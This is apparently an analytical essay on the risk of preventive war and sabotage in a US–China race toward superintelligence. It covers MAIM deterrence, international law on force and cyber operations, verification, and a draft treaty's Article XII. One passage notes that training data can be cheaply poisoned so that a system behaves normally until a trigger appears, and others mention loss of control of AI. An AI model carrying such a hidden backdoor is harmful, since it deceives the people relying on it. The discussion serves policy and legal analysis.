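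Suppose two states share benefits worth 10 a year and look ten years ahead, so 100 is at stake. If they fight, each side loses 20 and the winner takes all the remaining benefits. Today each has an even chance of winning, so war is worth 50 − 20 = 30 to each. Next year, when 90 remains, the rising state's chance of winning will be 90 per cent. War would then be worth 0.1 × 90 − 20 = −11 to the declining state. It could no longer credibly threaten to fight, so its rival could leave it with nothing. The most the rising state can hand over before the shift is this year's 10. Since 10 is less than 30, the declining state attacks now.

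Both would have done better under a bargain that gave the declining state 4 a year and its rival 6, for totals of 40 and 60. The bargain fails only because the rising state would have no reason to keep it after the first year. A smaller shift need not cause a war. If the rising state's chance of winning went up only to 55 per cent, a war next year would still be worth about 20 to the declining state, so its rival would have to leave it at least that much. Adding this year's 10 would make waiting worth slightly more than attacking.

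### What a decisive strategic advantage adds

For Patell and Guest, a decisive strategic advantage is also one that its holder can keep indefinitely. If the rising state in the example gained one, its chance of winning would approach 100 per cent and its losses would fall towards zero. The declining state could not recover later, so this year would be its last chance to act.

Such an advantage would also make promises less believable. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained by it. Other governments would have little leverage over a state that dominated them all. This is the case in which the weight on the future in Guzman's model drops towards zero. Even a large sum pledged as a guarantee could look trivial after AI had multiplied the size of the economy.

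Accepting some loss now as proof of good faith would not help the United States much either. An aggressive government would accept the same loss, because it has even more to gain from avoiding an attack until it is ready. Even an adversary that trusted the present leaders would have to worry about their successors, or about how so much power might change the present leaders. The United States has already pledged to respect other states' sovereignty, in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China. Patell and Guest suggest writing the same principle into the specifications for how American AI systems should behave, but developers cannot yet make a system follow such a rule reliably, and a foreign government would struggle to check that it did.

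Patell and Guest are more hopeful about an adversary that is unsure whether the United States would destroy it. To fear destruction, it has to believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that the United States would use it to destroy its rivals. If it gives the first a 50 per cent chance, and each of the others a 50 per cent chance assuming those before it are true, the overall probability is 12.5 per cent. Modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack. But if its leaders regard the threat as existential, even a small probability may seem to justify a strike.

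### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that states would act before they knew how large a military lead superintelligence would give a rival. It distinguishes two kinds of lead. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could, for example, wreck a rival's infrastructure by cyberattack, but would still have to fear the rival's nuclear weapons. A "strategic monopoly" would remove that fear too, perhaps by revealing the position of every submarine and mobile missile launcher.

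"Superintelligence Strategy" suggests that a state might build superintelligence by handing AI research over to AI. It describes a hypothetical system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, with 10,000 copies working together. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would fit into a year.

The owner of a superintelligence could dominate everyone else, and if it lost control of the AI, every country might suffer. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect states to disable any project that looks like a bid for monopoly, and they expect this threat to deter such bids. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a more peaceful conclusion. In its game-theoretic models of the race, shared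 dangers such as loss of control could give rivals a reason to cooperate.

The attacks in MAIM escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying, then use insiders or hackers to covertly sabotage a rival's training runs. It would next launch open cyberattacks on power or cooling systems, followed by missile strikes on data centres, which Hendrycks and colleagues think are probably unnecessary. The final step is to threaten targets unrelated to AI.

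Hendrycks and colleagues say that the AI powers are already in a state of MAIM, but that governments must work to maintain it. They want governments to make clear what would provoke each response, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They also want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, following the model of the ABM Treaty, which deliberately kept both superpowers vulnerable.

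The analogy between mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and nuclear deterrence is weakest in what triggers the response. Under MAIM, a state threatens to attack a rival because of its research, rather than in retaliation for an attack as under mutual assured destruction, so the deterrent is itself a threat of preventive action.

### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from the American research organization RAND, argues that the threat is not credible. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the other side's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold at which to attack.

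Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the case for MAIM into three claims and gives each a probability. The first is that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence (70 per cent). The second is that China would then delay American development by at least six months through sabotage or attack (60 per cent). The third is that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent). Multiplying the three gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM works as described. The first two alone give 42 per cent, which is more relevant to whether a state would strike. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show that someone can doubt that MAIM would keep the peace and still think attacks fairly likely.

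Delaney also argues that deterrence can work without a clear threshold. Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, and that uncertainty makes it careful. A state could start with small acts of sabotage and escalate gradually to show how seriously it took the matter. But China might hold back if it expected to catch up, for instance by stealing American models.

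*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends nearly the opposite of MAIM. The United States would make its AI industry resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, so that neither side had to win the race to be safe. Resilience weakens the motive for a preventive strike by making an attack less effective, but it also reduces the vulnerability that makes a state's rivals less afraid. A state that started to harden its data centres could also tempt a frightened rival to strike before the work was finished.

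### When leaders would be most tempted

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also from RAND, consider three scenarios and judge the probability of war low in absolute terms. Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, lists the four variables they use:

- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
- how well preventive measures would work
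- what those measures would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway

States are most likely to attack when their leaders believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that these will arrive quickly and last.

Burdette and Demelash also conclude that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. Judging by their variables, this may be because a state that already has AGI knows what it can do and may expect its attack to work, while a state that is behind would be attacking a stronger opponent based on a forecast. The United States had a similar monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949 but did not attack to keep it.

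The leading state's motive has already entered American policy debate. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, advises American policymakers to use a simulated crisis to rehearse when and how they might act to keep AGI out of China's hands. The South China Morning Post, as quoted in the blog *Quick Luddite Notes*, reported that Jacob Stokes of the institute wanted agencies to start working out what intelligence would justify extreme measures, including strikes on Chinese data centres. Neither proposal is government policy.

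In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about where the danger lies. For Karl Mueller, a co-author of the resilience strategy, whether AGI would let a state disarm its rivals matters less than whether the rivals' leaders think it would. He likens China, if it saw itself decisively losing the race, to Japan in 1941, which began a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. He advises the US government not to oversell AGI's military potential, but admits that companies seeking investment get more attention. Import AI points out that explaining to officials how powerful AI may become could make an attack more likely, but that keeping them uninformed is also risky, since they might discover the danger late and panic.

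Sarah Kreps worries most about a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is to superintelligence, and thinks a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the problem, because it leads companies and governments to neglect safety. He also warns that a state that believed its nuclear deterrent was about to fail might feel it had to strike first. Powell's result counts against relying on openness alone, since in the example above both states knew everything and one still attacked.

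### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

The American political scientist James Fearon, whose 1995 article helped establish the commitment problem as an explanation of war, doubts that AI would shift power enough to cause a war between nuclear-armed states. To escape the threat of nuclear retaliation, a state would have to destroy all of a rival's nuclear forces in one strike or stop nearly every weapon the rival launched.

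To disarm a nuclear rival, an attacker would have to find its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores, and destroy them at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation nobody could rehearse, and the defender could add decoys or disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into a port. Fearon points to North Korea, which has a tiny economy and 7 per cent of the population of the United States, but is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. By the same logic, even a country that AI had made immensely rich could not safely conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

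If Fearon is right, the declining state in the example never loses its ability to threaten, so it has much less reason to attack. Nuclear weapons also make attacking more dangerous for it. He accepts that AI might somewhat improve a first strike's odds of success, and that in a crisis each side could fear that the other was about to strike.

His argument is weakest on timing, because countermeasures also take years. An OpenAI paper on international security describes a thought experiment in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. Before the last of twelve planned American missile submarines first went on patrol, the science would be fifty years ahead of the level otherwise expected at the end of that submarine's service life. The new sensors would also take time to build, but a government might not feel safe merely because it could eventually restore its deterrent.

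Fearon doubts the value of trying to define something nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. People could hardly conceive of viruses before modern medicine, but biological warfare turned out to be a real risk.

They are nevertheless unsure that states would start a preventive war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme, and it is hard to picture a state risking nuclear war over research that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States ran that risk in the Cuban missile crisis rather than let a rival gain what it feared would be a decisive advantage. They think leaders would be especially likely to do so again if the other side's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

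Kennedy had photographs of the missiles in Cuba and still chose a quarantine over an air strike, which makes the Cuban comparison less alarming. Rendall and colleagues also point to Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. An AI race could make a crisis there more likely to turn into war, even if neither side planned to attack the other's laboratories.

### How an AI programme differs from a nuclear one

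Hendrycks and colleagues cite American planning against China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s as a precedent. As targets, AI projects differ from nuclear programmes in ways that matter to an attacker.

| | Nuclear programme | AI programme |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility of the danger point | Special plants and test sites give some warning | Satellites can see a data centre but not what its systems can do |
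| Number of targets | Usually a few plants | Possibly hundreds, and software can be copied |
| Covert options | Commandos, sabotage and cyberattack | Many, and some would look like ordinary faults |
| Nuclear retaliation | China in 1964, Iraq in 1981 and Iran in 2025 had no usable nuclear weapons | The United States and China can each destroy the other's cities |

Even nuclear programmes were hard for outsiders to assess. American analysts misjudged the date of the first Soviet bomb and the source of China's uranium. AI may offer no visible sign comparable to the test tower at Lop Nur, and CNAS warns that AGI may not emerge at a single moment or in a way outsiders can observe. Leaders might keep postponing a decision because it never seems urgent, or they might equally strike early for fear of acting too late.

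The number of targets gives the defender some advantage, but Delaney notes that computing power is still very centralized, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. An attacker could therefore do serious damage by hitting a few large sites, although copies of the models might survive elsewhere. The value of a delay also depends on the pace of the race. Robert Johnson thought that delaying the Chinese bomb by four or five years would not justify the risks. In a race that squeezed a decade of progress into a year, a six-month delay might seem far more valuable.

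AI programmes look most exposed to covert attack. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so a developer might mistake sabotage for its own engineers' errors. Karl Mueller observes that a threat of retaliation does little to deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden. But attacks small enough to hide may achieve less, which could tempt the attacker to launch a larger one.

The risk of nuclear retaliation is the strongest reason to expect states to refrain from open attack. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, so such buildings are already targets in war, but neither country has nuclear weapons. Between the United States and China, fear of escalation would probably lead a frightened government to choose sabotage instead. Sabotage is less deadly than a missile strike, but each side would have to guess how the other would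 react if it discovered the sabotage.

### Law and norms in the strategic debate

Law has a small place in this debate. Karl Mueller writes in a footnote that pre-emptive war may be legal but that merely preventive war usually is not. In their chapter on deterrence, Hendrycks and colleagues weigh escalation and diplomatic fallout without asking whether the UN Charter permits the attacks they describe. They are also sceptical of treaties, calling a moratorium on AI development "toothless" without verification and expecting states to break their agreements unless someone threatens force.

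Delaney gives more weight to norms. He doubts that China would escalate far, partly because missile strikes on another country's civilian AI projects are well outside accepted behaviour, while cyberattacks are already normal. But he adds that accepted ideas about strategy can change quickly, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s.

Brundage comes closest to drawing a legal distinction, between a strike by one frightened state and a coalition's threat of force against a state that has broken well-defined safety standards. The coalition could at least point to a rule that others can examine. But no such standards exist yet, and if the coalition asked the Security Council to authorize enforcement against the United States or China, either country could veto the request.

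## Which restraints could survive fear of a rival's superintelligence

Suppose intelligence officials tell their government that a rival state is months from building superintelligence. They are fairly confident but have no proof. Both states have nuclear weapons and permanent seats on the Security Council, as the United States and China do. The government can protest, negotiate, secretly sabotage the rival's training runs or bomb the data centres where they run. It can also move from one to the next, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to do under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

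### The law on the four options

A protest is lawful. So are most unfriendly measures short of force, such as expelling diplomats or refusing to sell chips.

Negotiation is lawful too, unless the government backs it with a threat to bomb. Article 2(4) forbids threats as well as force, and the International Court said in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that threatening an illegal use of force is itself illegal. Under the law of treaties, an agreement obtained by such a threat is void. The missile strikes in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction therefore raise a legal problem before anyone launches them, because the scheme depends on rivals knowing that the strikes may come.

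Bombing a data centre in another country is a use of force. The rival would veto any Security Council authorization, so the government would have to claim self-defence, which requires an armed attack or at least an imminent one. Corn and Jensen's *“Attacking” Big Data* (2023) examines a similar case, whether the United States could lawfully disrupt Chinese AI development. In a summary for the Lieber Institute, they conclude that China's work on AI is "extremely unlikely" to count as an imminent armed attack or a use of force, which would rule out self-defence.

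The government's best reply would be that an attack is imminent once the last chance to prevent it is about to pass. Some Western lawyers accept that reading when an enemy has already decided to attack, but building a powerful system does not show that the rival has made that decision. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, criticizes the rules on force as "myopic" because they cover starting and fighting wars but neglect peacetime preparations. Lubin is concerned with weapons whose design leads soldiers to break the laws of war, but because of the same gap, the law on force barely covers a state that is building superintelligence.

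Sabotage is the least settled option. Corn and Jensen think that most cyber operations are unlikely to count as force, including poisoning a rival's training data, which means corrupting it so that the finished system works badly. Many lawyers consider the Stuxnet attack on Iran's centrifuges a use of force, but according to the Lieber Institute summary, no state has said so. An operation that set a data centre on fire would be much more likely to count as force.

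Sabotage that falls short of force may still break the rule against intervention, which forbids one state to coerce another over matters the other has the right to decide. Corn and Jensen argue that this depends on the saboteur's intent. Corrupting data to dictate the rival's policy may be coercion, while a narrower operation that only slows the rival's work may not be. They conclude that international law does not forbid all such operations, though they do not recommend them.

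### What inspectors and clear rules could do

Under the managerial model, the government would find out what the rival's known systems can do, and whether the rival is hiding others, before acting. Patell and Guest find both hard to establish. Methods for checking a system's abilities are new, and a developer that opens its work to inspectors may reveal how to copy it. Ruling out a hidden project might require tracking much of a country's computing hardware.

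Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, are more hopeful about the hardware, because training an advanced system takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Their draft treaty would ban training runs using more than 10²⁴ calculations. States would also have to keep any group of more than 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility.

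A fixed limit on computing would soon be out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years a developer would need only about 4 × 10²² calculations to do what takes 10²⁴ today. They therefore also want to restrict research into better methods, although they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

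The United States and China have nothing like this. In September 2026 they agreed on an incident channel and planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The November agreement on keeping humans involved in military decisions, which AsiaOne reported, would still let a human order the bombing. The government could not learn from either agreement how close its rival is to superintelligence, and it could not build an inspection system in a few months.

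Leaders also have to believe the information they get. In March 2025 the US Director of National Intelligence testified that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, as the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* reports. The United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites three months later.

Franck's theory predicts that a clear rule will restrain a government more than a vague one. The ban on force clearly covers bombing, but states disagree about cyber intrusions. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) finds three groups. France and the 55-member African Union hold that entering another state's networks without permission is always unlawful. Most Western states and Japan consider it unlawful only if it has some effect, such as physical damage, lost function or interference with the work of government. Britain does not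 accept that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided taking a clear position.

These differences matter for the methods the government would most likely use. Researchers have shown that an attacker could have poisoned parts of the data used to train major AI models for as little as $60. A poisoned system may behave normally until a trigger appears, so a state that has to prove damage might wait years for evidence. Kurosaki thinks customary law is moving towards the African Union's view. If so, more sabotage would become unlawful without becoming a use of force.

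The government would also struggle to accuse its rival of a violation, because no treaty limits how capable an AI system may be. Harold Koh wants lawyers to fill such gaps, and *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) urges them to begin regulating AI internationally without delay. Even an urgent effort would probably take longer than the government believes it has.

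### Who could object, and who would mind

Koh's theory of transnational legal process depends on officials who know about a plan and have time to oppose it. Bombing a nuclear-armed state would involve military commanders, ministers and government lawyers, and some of them would probably object. But a small intelligence unit could prepare sabotage without most of them knowing.

American law illustrates the difference. The president normally has to tell the intelligence committees of Congress about a covert action before it starts. Patell and Guest describe several ways around this. In "extraordinary circumstances" the president may tell only eight senior members, or may report afterwards "in a timely fashion", a phrase that Congress and the White House have interpreted differently. The president can also keep renewing the restriction on who is told.

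Patell and Guest would tighten these exceptions and require consultation with Congress before any first strike. They warn that the wording would matter. For example, a 2014 bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected to last, more than a week. It might not cover a strike by autonomous weapons that lasted one night.

Reputation, which Guzman's theory relies on, is more likely to influence the frightened government than to influence a rival that may soon have a decisive strategic advantage. If the government attacks and succeeds, the race goes on and it will still need allies, trade and imported chipmaking equipment, so it has reason to care how other states see the attack. But it weighs their anger against permanent subjection to the rival, so concern for its reputation is more likely to change how it attacks than to stop it attacking.

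Moral self-image could work in the same way. In 1962 Robert Kennedy objected to a surprise attack that would have killed thousands of Cubans. Bombing a data centre at night might kill very few people, and leaders who saw superintelligence as a threat to everyone could tell themselves they were preventing a catastrophe. They might still be ashamed to cut off computing services that hospitals and banks depend on, but corrupting a training run would trouble them less.

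A government with large data centres also has reason not to make attacks on them normal. Kurosaki describes a similar conflict over model weights, the numbers a system learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the system, and American officials have treated the most advanced ones as a national security asset. But the United States has kept its legal position vague. This leaves its agencies free to enter foreign networks, but it also leaves the country without clear legal ground to object when others enter American networks.

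Secrecy eases this conflict. Under the reasoning of the Nicaragua judgment, which Kurosaki applies to cyber operations, a state that breaks a rule but denies doing so leaves the rule intact. China denied the theft of American personnel records revealed in 2015, and Russia denied the later SolarWinds intrusion, so neither claimed a new right. The government could deny sabotage in the same way. It could hardly deny an air strike, and publicly defending one as lawful would give its rival an argument to use later. But denial protects only the legal rule, and a rival that discovers the sabotage can still copy it.

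| Restraint | What it needs | Whether the scenario provides it | Option it affects most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared information and verification | Proof of what systems can do and that none are hidden | Barely: there are talks and an incident channel, but no inspections | Makes negotiating and waiting safer |
| Clear rules | Agreement on which acts are forbidden | Yes for bombing, but not for much sabotage or for building AI | Bombing |
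| Lawyers and institutions | Knowledge of the plan, and time and power to delay it | Partly, and less for covert action | Bombing |
| Reputation and the need for allies | A future in which the government needs other states | Yes, if it expects its attack to succeed | Bombing, and sabotage if others discover it |
| Self-image | Leaders who find a surprise attack shameful | Uncertain, and weaker if few people would die | Bombing |
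| Fear of setting a precedent | Similar assets that the government wants to protect | Yes, for any state with a large AI industry | Bombing it would have to defend in public |

### Whether law only changes the method

Most of these restraints are stronger against bombing than against sabotage. This suggests the hypothesis that law moves states from open strikes to covert sabotage more often than it stops them from attacking at all.

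Suppose the government sees a 50 per cent chance that superintelligence will let the rival cause it 100 units of harm. Its expected loss from waiting is 50. Leaving the law aside, it expects to lose 30 by bombing the project and 34 by sabotaging it, because it thinks bombing is more likely to work. Breaking the law brings a hostile reaction, which is stronger for bombing than for sabotage.

| | Wait and negotiate | Sabotage | Bomb |
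|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, leaving the law aside | 50 | 34 | 30 |
| Loss added by the law | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 50 | 36 | 40 |

The law prevents the bombing by making sabotage look better, but the government still attacks. Waiting would become the best choice only if the law added more than 16 to the loss from sabotage and more than 20 to the loss from bombing. Verification could also make waiting the best choice. If inspectors persuaded the government that the chance of harm was 30 per cent, the expected loss from waiting would fall to 30, below the totals for sabotage and bombing.

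The first row understates the expected loss from bombing a nuclear power. If fear of retaliation raised that loss to 80, the government would choose sabotage even without the law. Evidence for the hypothesis must therefore come from cases in which a state could have bombed fairly safely but chose sabotage, at some loss to itself, because sabotage was easier to defend in law.

Such cases are hard to find. The Lieber Institute summary gives several examples of sabotage in peacetime. In 1916 German agents in New York harbour blew up war materials bound for Germany's enemies. The United States was still neutral, and Germany did not want to provoke it into the war. States had not yet renounced war in the Kellogg-Briand Pact, so the ban on force cannot explain why Germany worked in secret. In the early 1980s the United States reportedly let the Soviet Union acquire doctored software that later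 caused a pipeline disaster, whereas an air strike on the pipeline would have risked nuclear war.

Iran is a better comparison because its enemies used both methods against the same plant. Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at Natanz around 2010, and aircraft bombed Natanz in June 2025. The text of the Charter had not changed, but by 2025 Israel had destroyed much of Iran's air defence and badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally, so an air strike had become safer. That change in military risk is enough to explain the change of method. Someone who favours the hypothesis could answer that the ban on force had also grown weaker by then, but that is harder to document.

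Sabotage may be rarer in peacetime than the debate over AI suggests. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that past sabotage has typically happened during wars, and that destroying data centres would dramatically escalate the present rivalry between the United States and China. It adds that governments are slow and may not develop the means of sabotage in time. A government that had not prepared to sabotage its rival covertly would have to choose between waiting and using force openly.

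The evidence therefore supports only a weak version of the hypothesis. Law may make sabotage slightly more attractive, but fear of retaliation explains the known cases at least as well. Law's small effect would still matter in a close decision. If it led a government to corrupt a nuclear-armed rival's training run instead of bombing the rival, it might prevent a far worse war.

### The Gulf data-centre strikes

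States have already attacked data centres, but not to stop a rival from developing AI. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that hit nearby reportedly damaged a third in Bahrain. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls the attack the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres.

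When Iran struck the Amazon data centres, it was already at war with the United States and Israel and had launched hundreds of drones and missiles at neighbouring states. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* reports that Iranian state television said the aim was to identify the centres' role in supporting enemy military and intelligence operations. The strikes are not evidence of whether a government at peace would start a war to prevent superintelligence.

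The strikes must also be judged under the laws of war, which apply once states are fighting. These laws allow an attack on a data centre only if the centre makes an effective contribution to military action and damaging it offers a definite military advantage. The test applies equally to the side that started the war and to its victim. Public reports do not show whether any military was using these centres. If none was or would have been, the strikes broke the laws of war.

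The damage does indicate what an attacker would face in the scenario. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps, and the centres were still not working normally ten days later. UNIDIR notes that the largest data centres are hard to hide and very expensive to protect against physical attack. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) argues that where states place data centres in peacetime and how they protect them may determine the danger to civilians in wartime. Keeping them away from cities would reduce that danger but might also make leaders less reluctant to bomb the centres.

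### Showing that one's own programme has limits

The rival could itself reduce the pressure by proving that it will not use superintelligence to dominate others. In the scenario, it would have to take the measures that Patell and Guest propose for the United States.

The strongest assurance would be a limit that makes it impossible for the rival to dominate. For example, the rival might build systems that cannot design new weapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks, or that refuse to do so even on its own government's orders. Patell and Guest call such steps foreclosure guarantees. But developers cannot yet make a system refuse reliably, and a system with no skill in weapons could still produce science that leads to them or help build a successor without the same limits. One proposal is to enforce limits through the chips themselves, but that technology could take several years to develop.

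A more unusual idea is for the rival to put a large share of its AI chips, as collateral, in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the rival attacked anyone. Unlike a promise, this would impose a loss even on a state that no longer cared about its reputation. But if AI made the rival enormously rich, losing the chips might matter little to it, and a state strong enough to dominate everyone might be able to take them back. Patell and Guest suggest pledging things that AI could not make more plentiful, such as historical artefacts.

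They also consider weapons that could fire only in response to an attack, and a mechanism that would destroy some of the owner's valuable assets if the owner struck first. They regard all these mechanisms as speculative and say the United States is very unlikely to accept them today.

Partial assurance may be enough, however. In the example above, the government stops preferring sabotage once it puts the chance of harm below 36 per cent. The limits could also be temporary if the government expected to catch up. Unlike most legal penalties, such assurance would weaken the motive for both sabotage and bombing.

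A public promise not to use weapons designed by AI carries a risk, because it could suggest that the state making it expects to have them soon. Patell and Guest think the benefit probably outweighs this risk. That seems plausible while the threat is distant, but a government that already believed it had only months left might take the promise as confirmation.

### A treaty that authorizes force

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let states use force against anyone who tries to build superintelligence. Article XII declares that superintelligence developed anywhere would threaten every party, and that self-defence under Article 51 may therefore require pre-emptive action. A party with "credible evidence" of a forbidden project could sabotage it, seize its chips or destroy the hardware in a military attack, whether or not the state responsible had joined the treaty.

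Article XII sets limits that an ordinary claim of self-defence often lacks:

- Force must be a last resort, necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, the party must try other measures first, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council.
- The party may not use the action to take territory, change a government or seize resources.
- It must publish a statement that explains its purpose, names its targets and says when it will stop.
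- An Executive Council, at first made up of the United States and China, reviews the action.

Other parties promise not to treat a "measured" action as aggression and not to retaliate.

Scher and colleagues argue that being open about force would strengthen deterrence and make abuse harder. In the scenario, the treaty would set a clear rule that the government could cite against its rival, which it now lacks. The government could point to a training run above the agreed limit as a violation, and the rival would know in advance what might provoke an attack.

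The draft treaty makes it easier to bomb a suspected site than to inspect it. An inspection on request needs the agreement of the whole Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. A party can use force without permission, because the Council reviews its action only afterwards. The draft encourages each state to gather its own intelligence, but intelligence can mislead. In 1964, American officials did not realize that China's uranium plant was already working. The treaty would serve its purpose better if it allowed an inspection over the objection of the state concerned.

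The promise not to retaliate would also be hard to rely on. A nuclear power whose data centres had been struck could say that the evidence was poor or that the attack was not "measured". The two members of the Council would then be reviewing an attack by one of them on the other.

Whether Article XII upholds the Charter or creates an exception to it depends on the target. A state that joined would have accepted in advance that others might use force on its territory, and consent can make foreign military action lawful. How far a state can bind itself in this way is disputed, especially if it objects when the attack comes. A 1960 treaty allowed Britain, Greece and Turkey each to act alone with the "sole aim" of restoring the constitutional order of Cyprus. Turkey invoked the treaty when it invaded in 1974 after a coup, although lawyers disagree about whether it permitted armed force. Turkish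 troops are still in the north of the island, which suggests that written limits may not control an army once it has arrived.

A state that had not joined the treaty would not have consented to Article XII. The article could therefore be applied to that state only under the right of self-defence, but developing superintelligence is not an armed attack. The treaty would be creating a new exception to the ban on force while describing it as an existing right. Article 103 of the UN Charter also provides that members' duties under the Charter prevail over their other agreements, so states cannot authorise each other to bomb a state outside the treaty.

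The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite do not solve this problem. Sanctions ordered by the Security Council are lawful but involve no force. The other precedents are Stuxnet, the strikes on Iran in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. No government has admitted to Stuxnet, and the legality of both bombing campaigns is disputed. These three cases show that states attack weapons programmes, but not that the Charter allows them to.

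The case for Article XII would be much stronger if nearly every state joined. Governments can change their interpretation of Article 51 if they broadly agree, and a limited exception that they had agreed on and publicly justified would be easier to contain than separate claims by frightened governments. The exception might still spread, since a state could make the same argument about a rival's nuclear plant or biological laboratory.

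The parties would not need the exception if the Security Council authorized force against a particular project. If the United States and China led the coalition, neither would have reason to block action against a secret project in a smaller country, although Britain, France and Russia would also have to withhold their vetoes. In the scenario, the rival could veto the authorization, so the legal case for bombing the rival would rest on the consent it gave when it joined the treaty.
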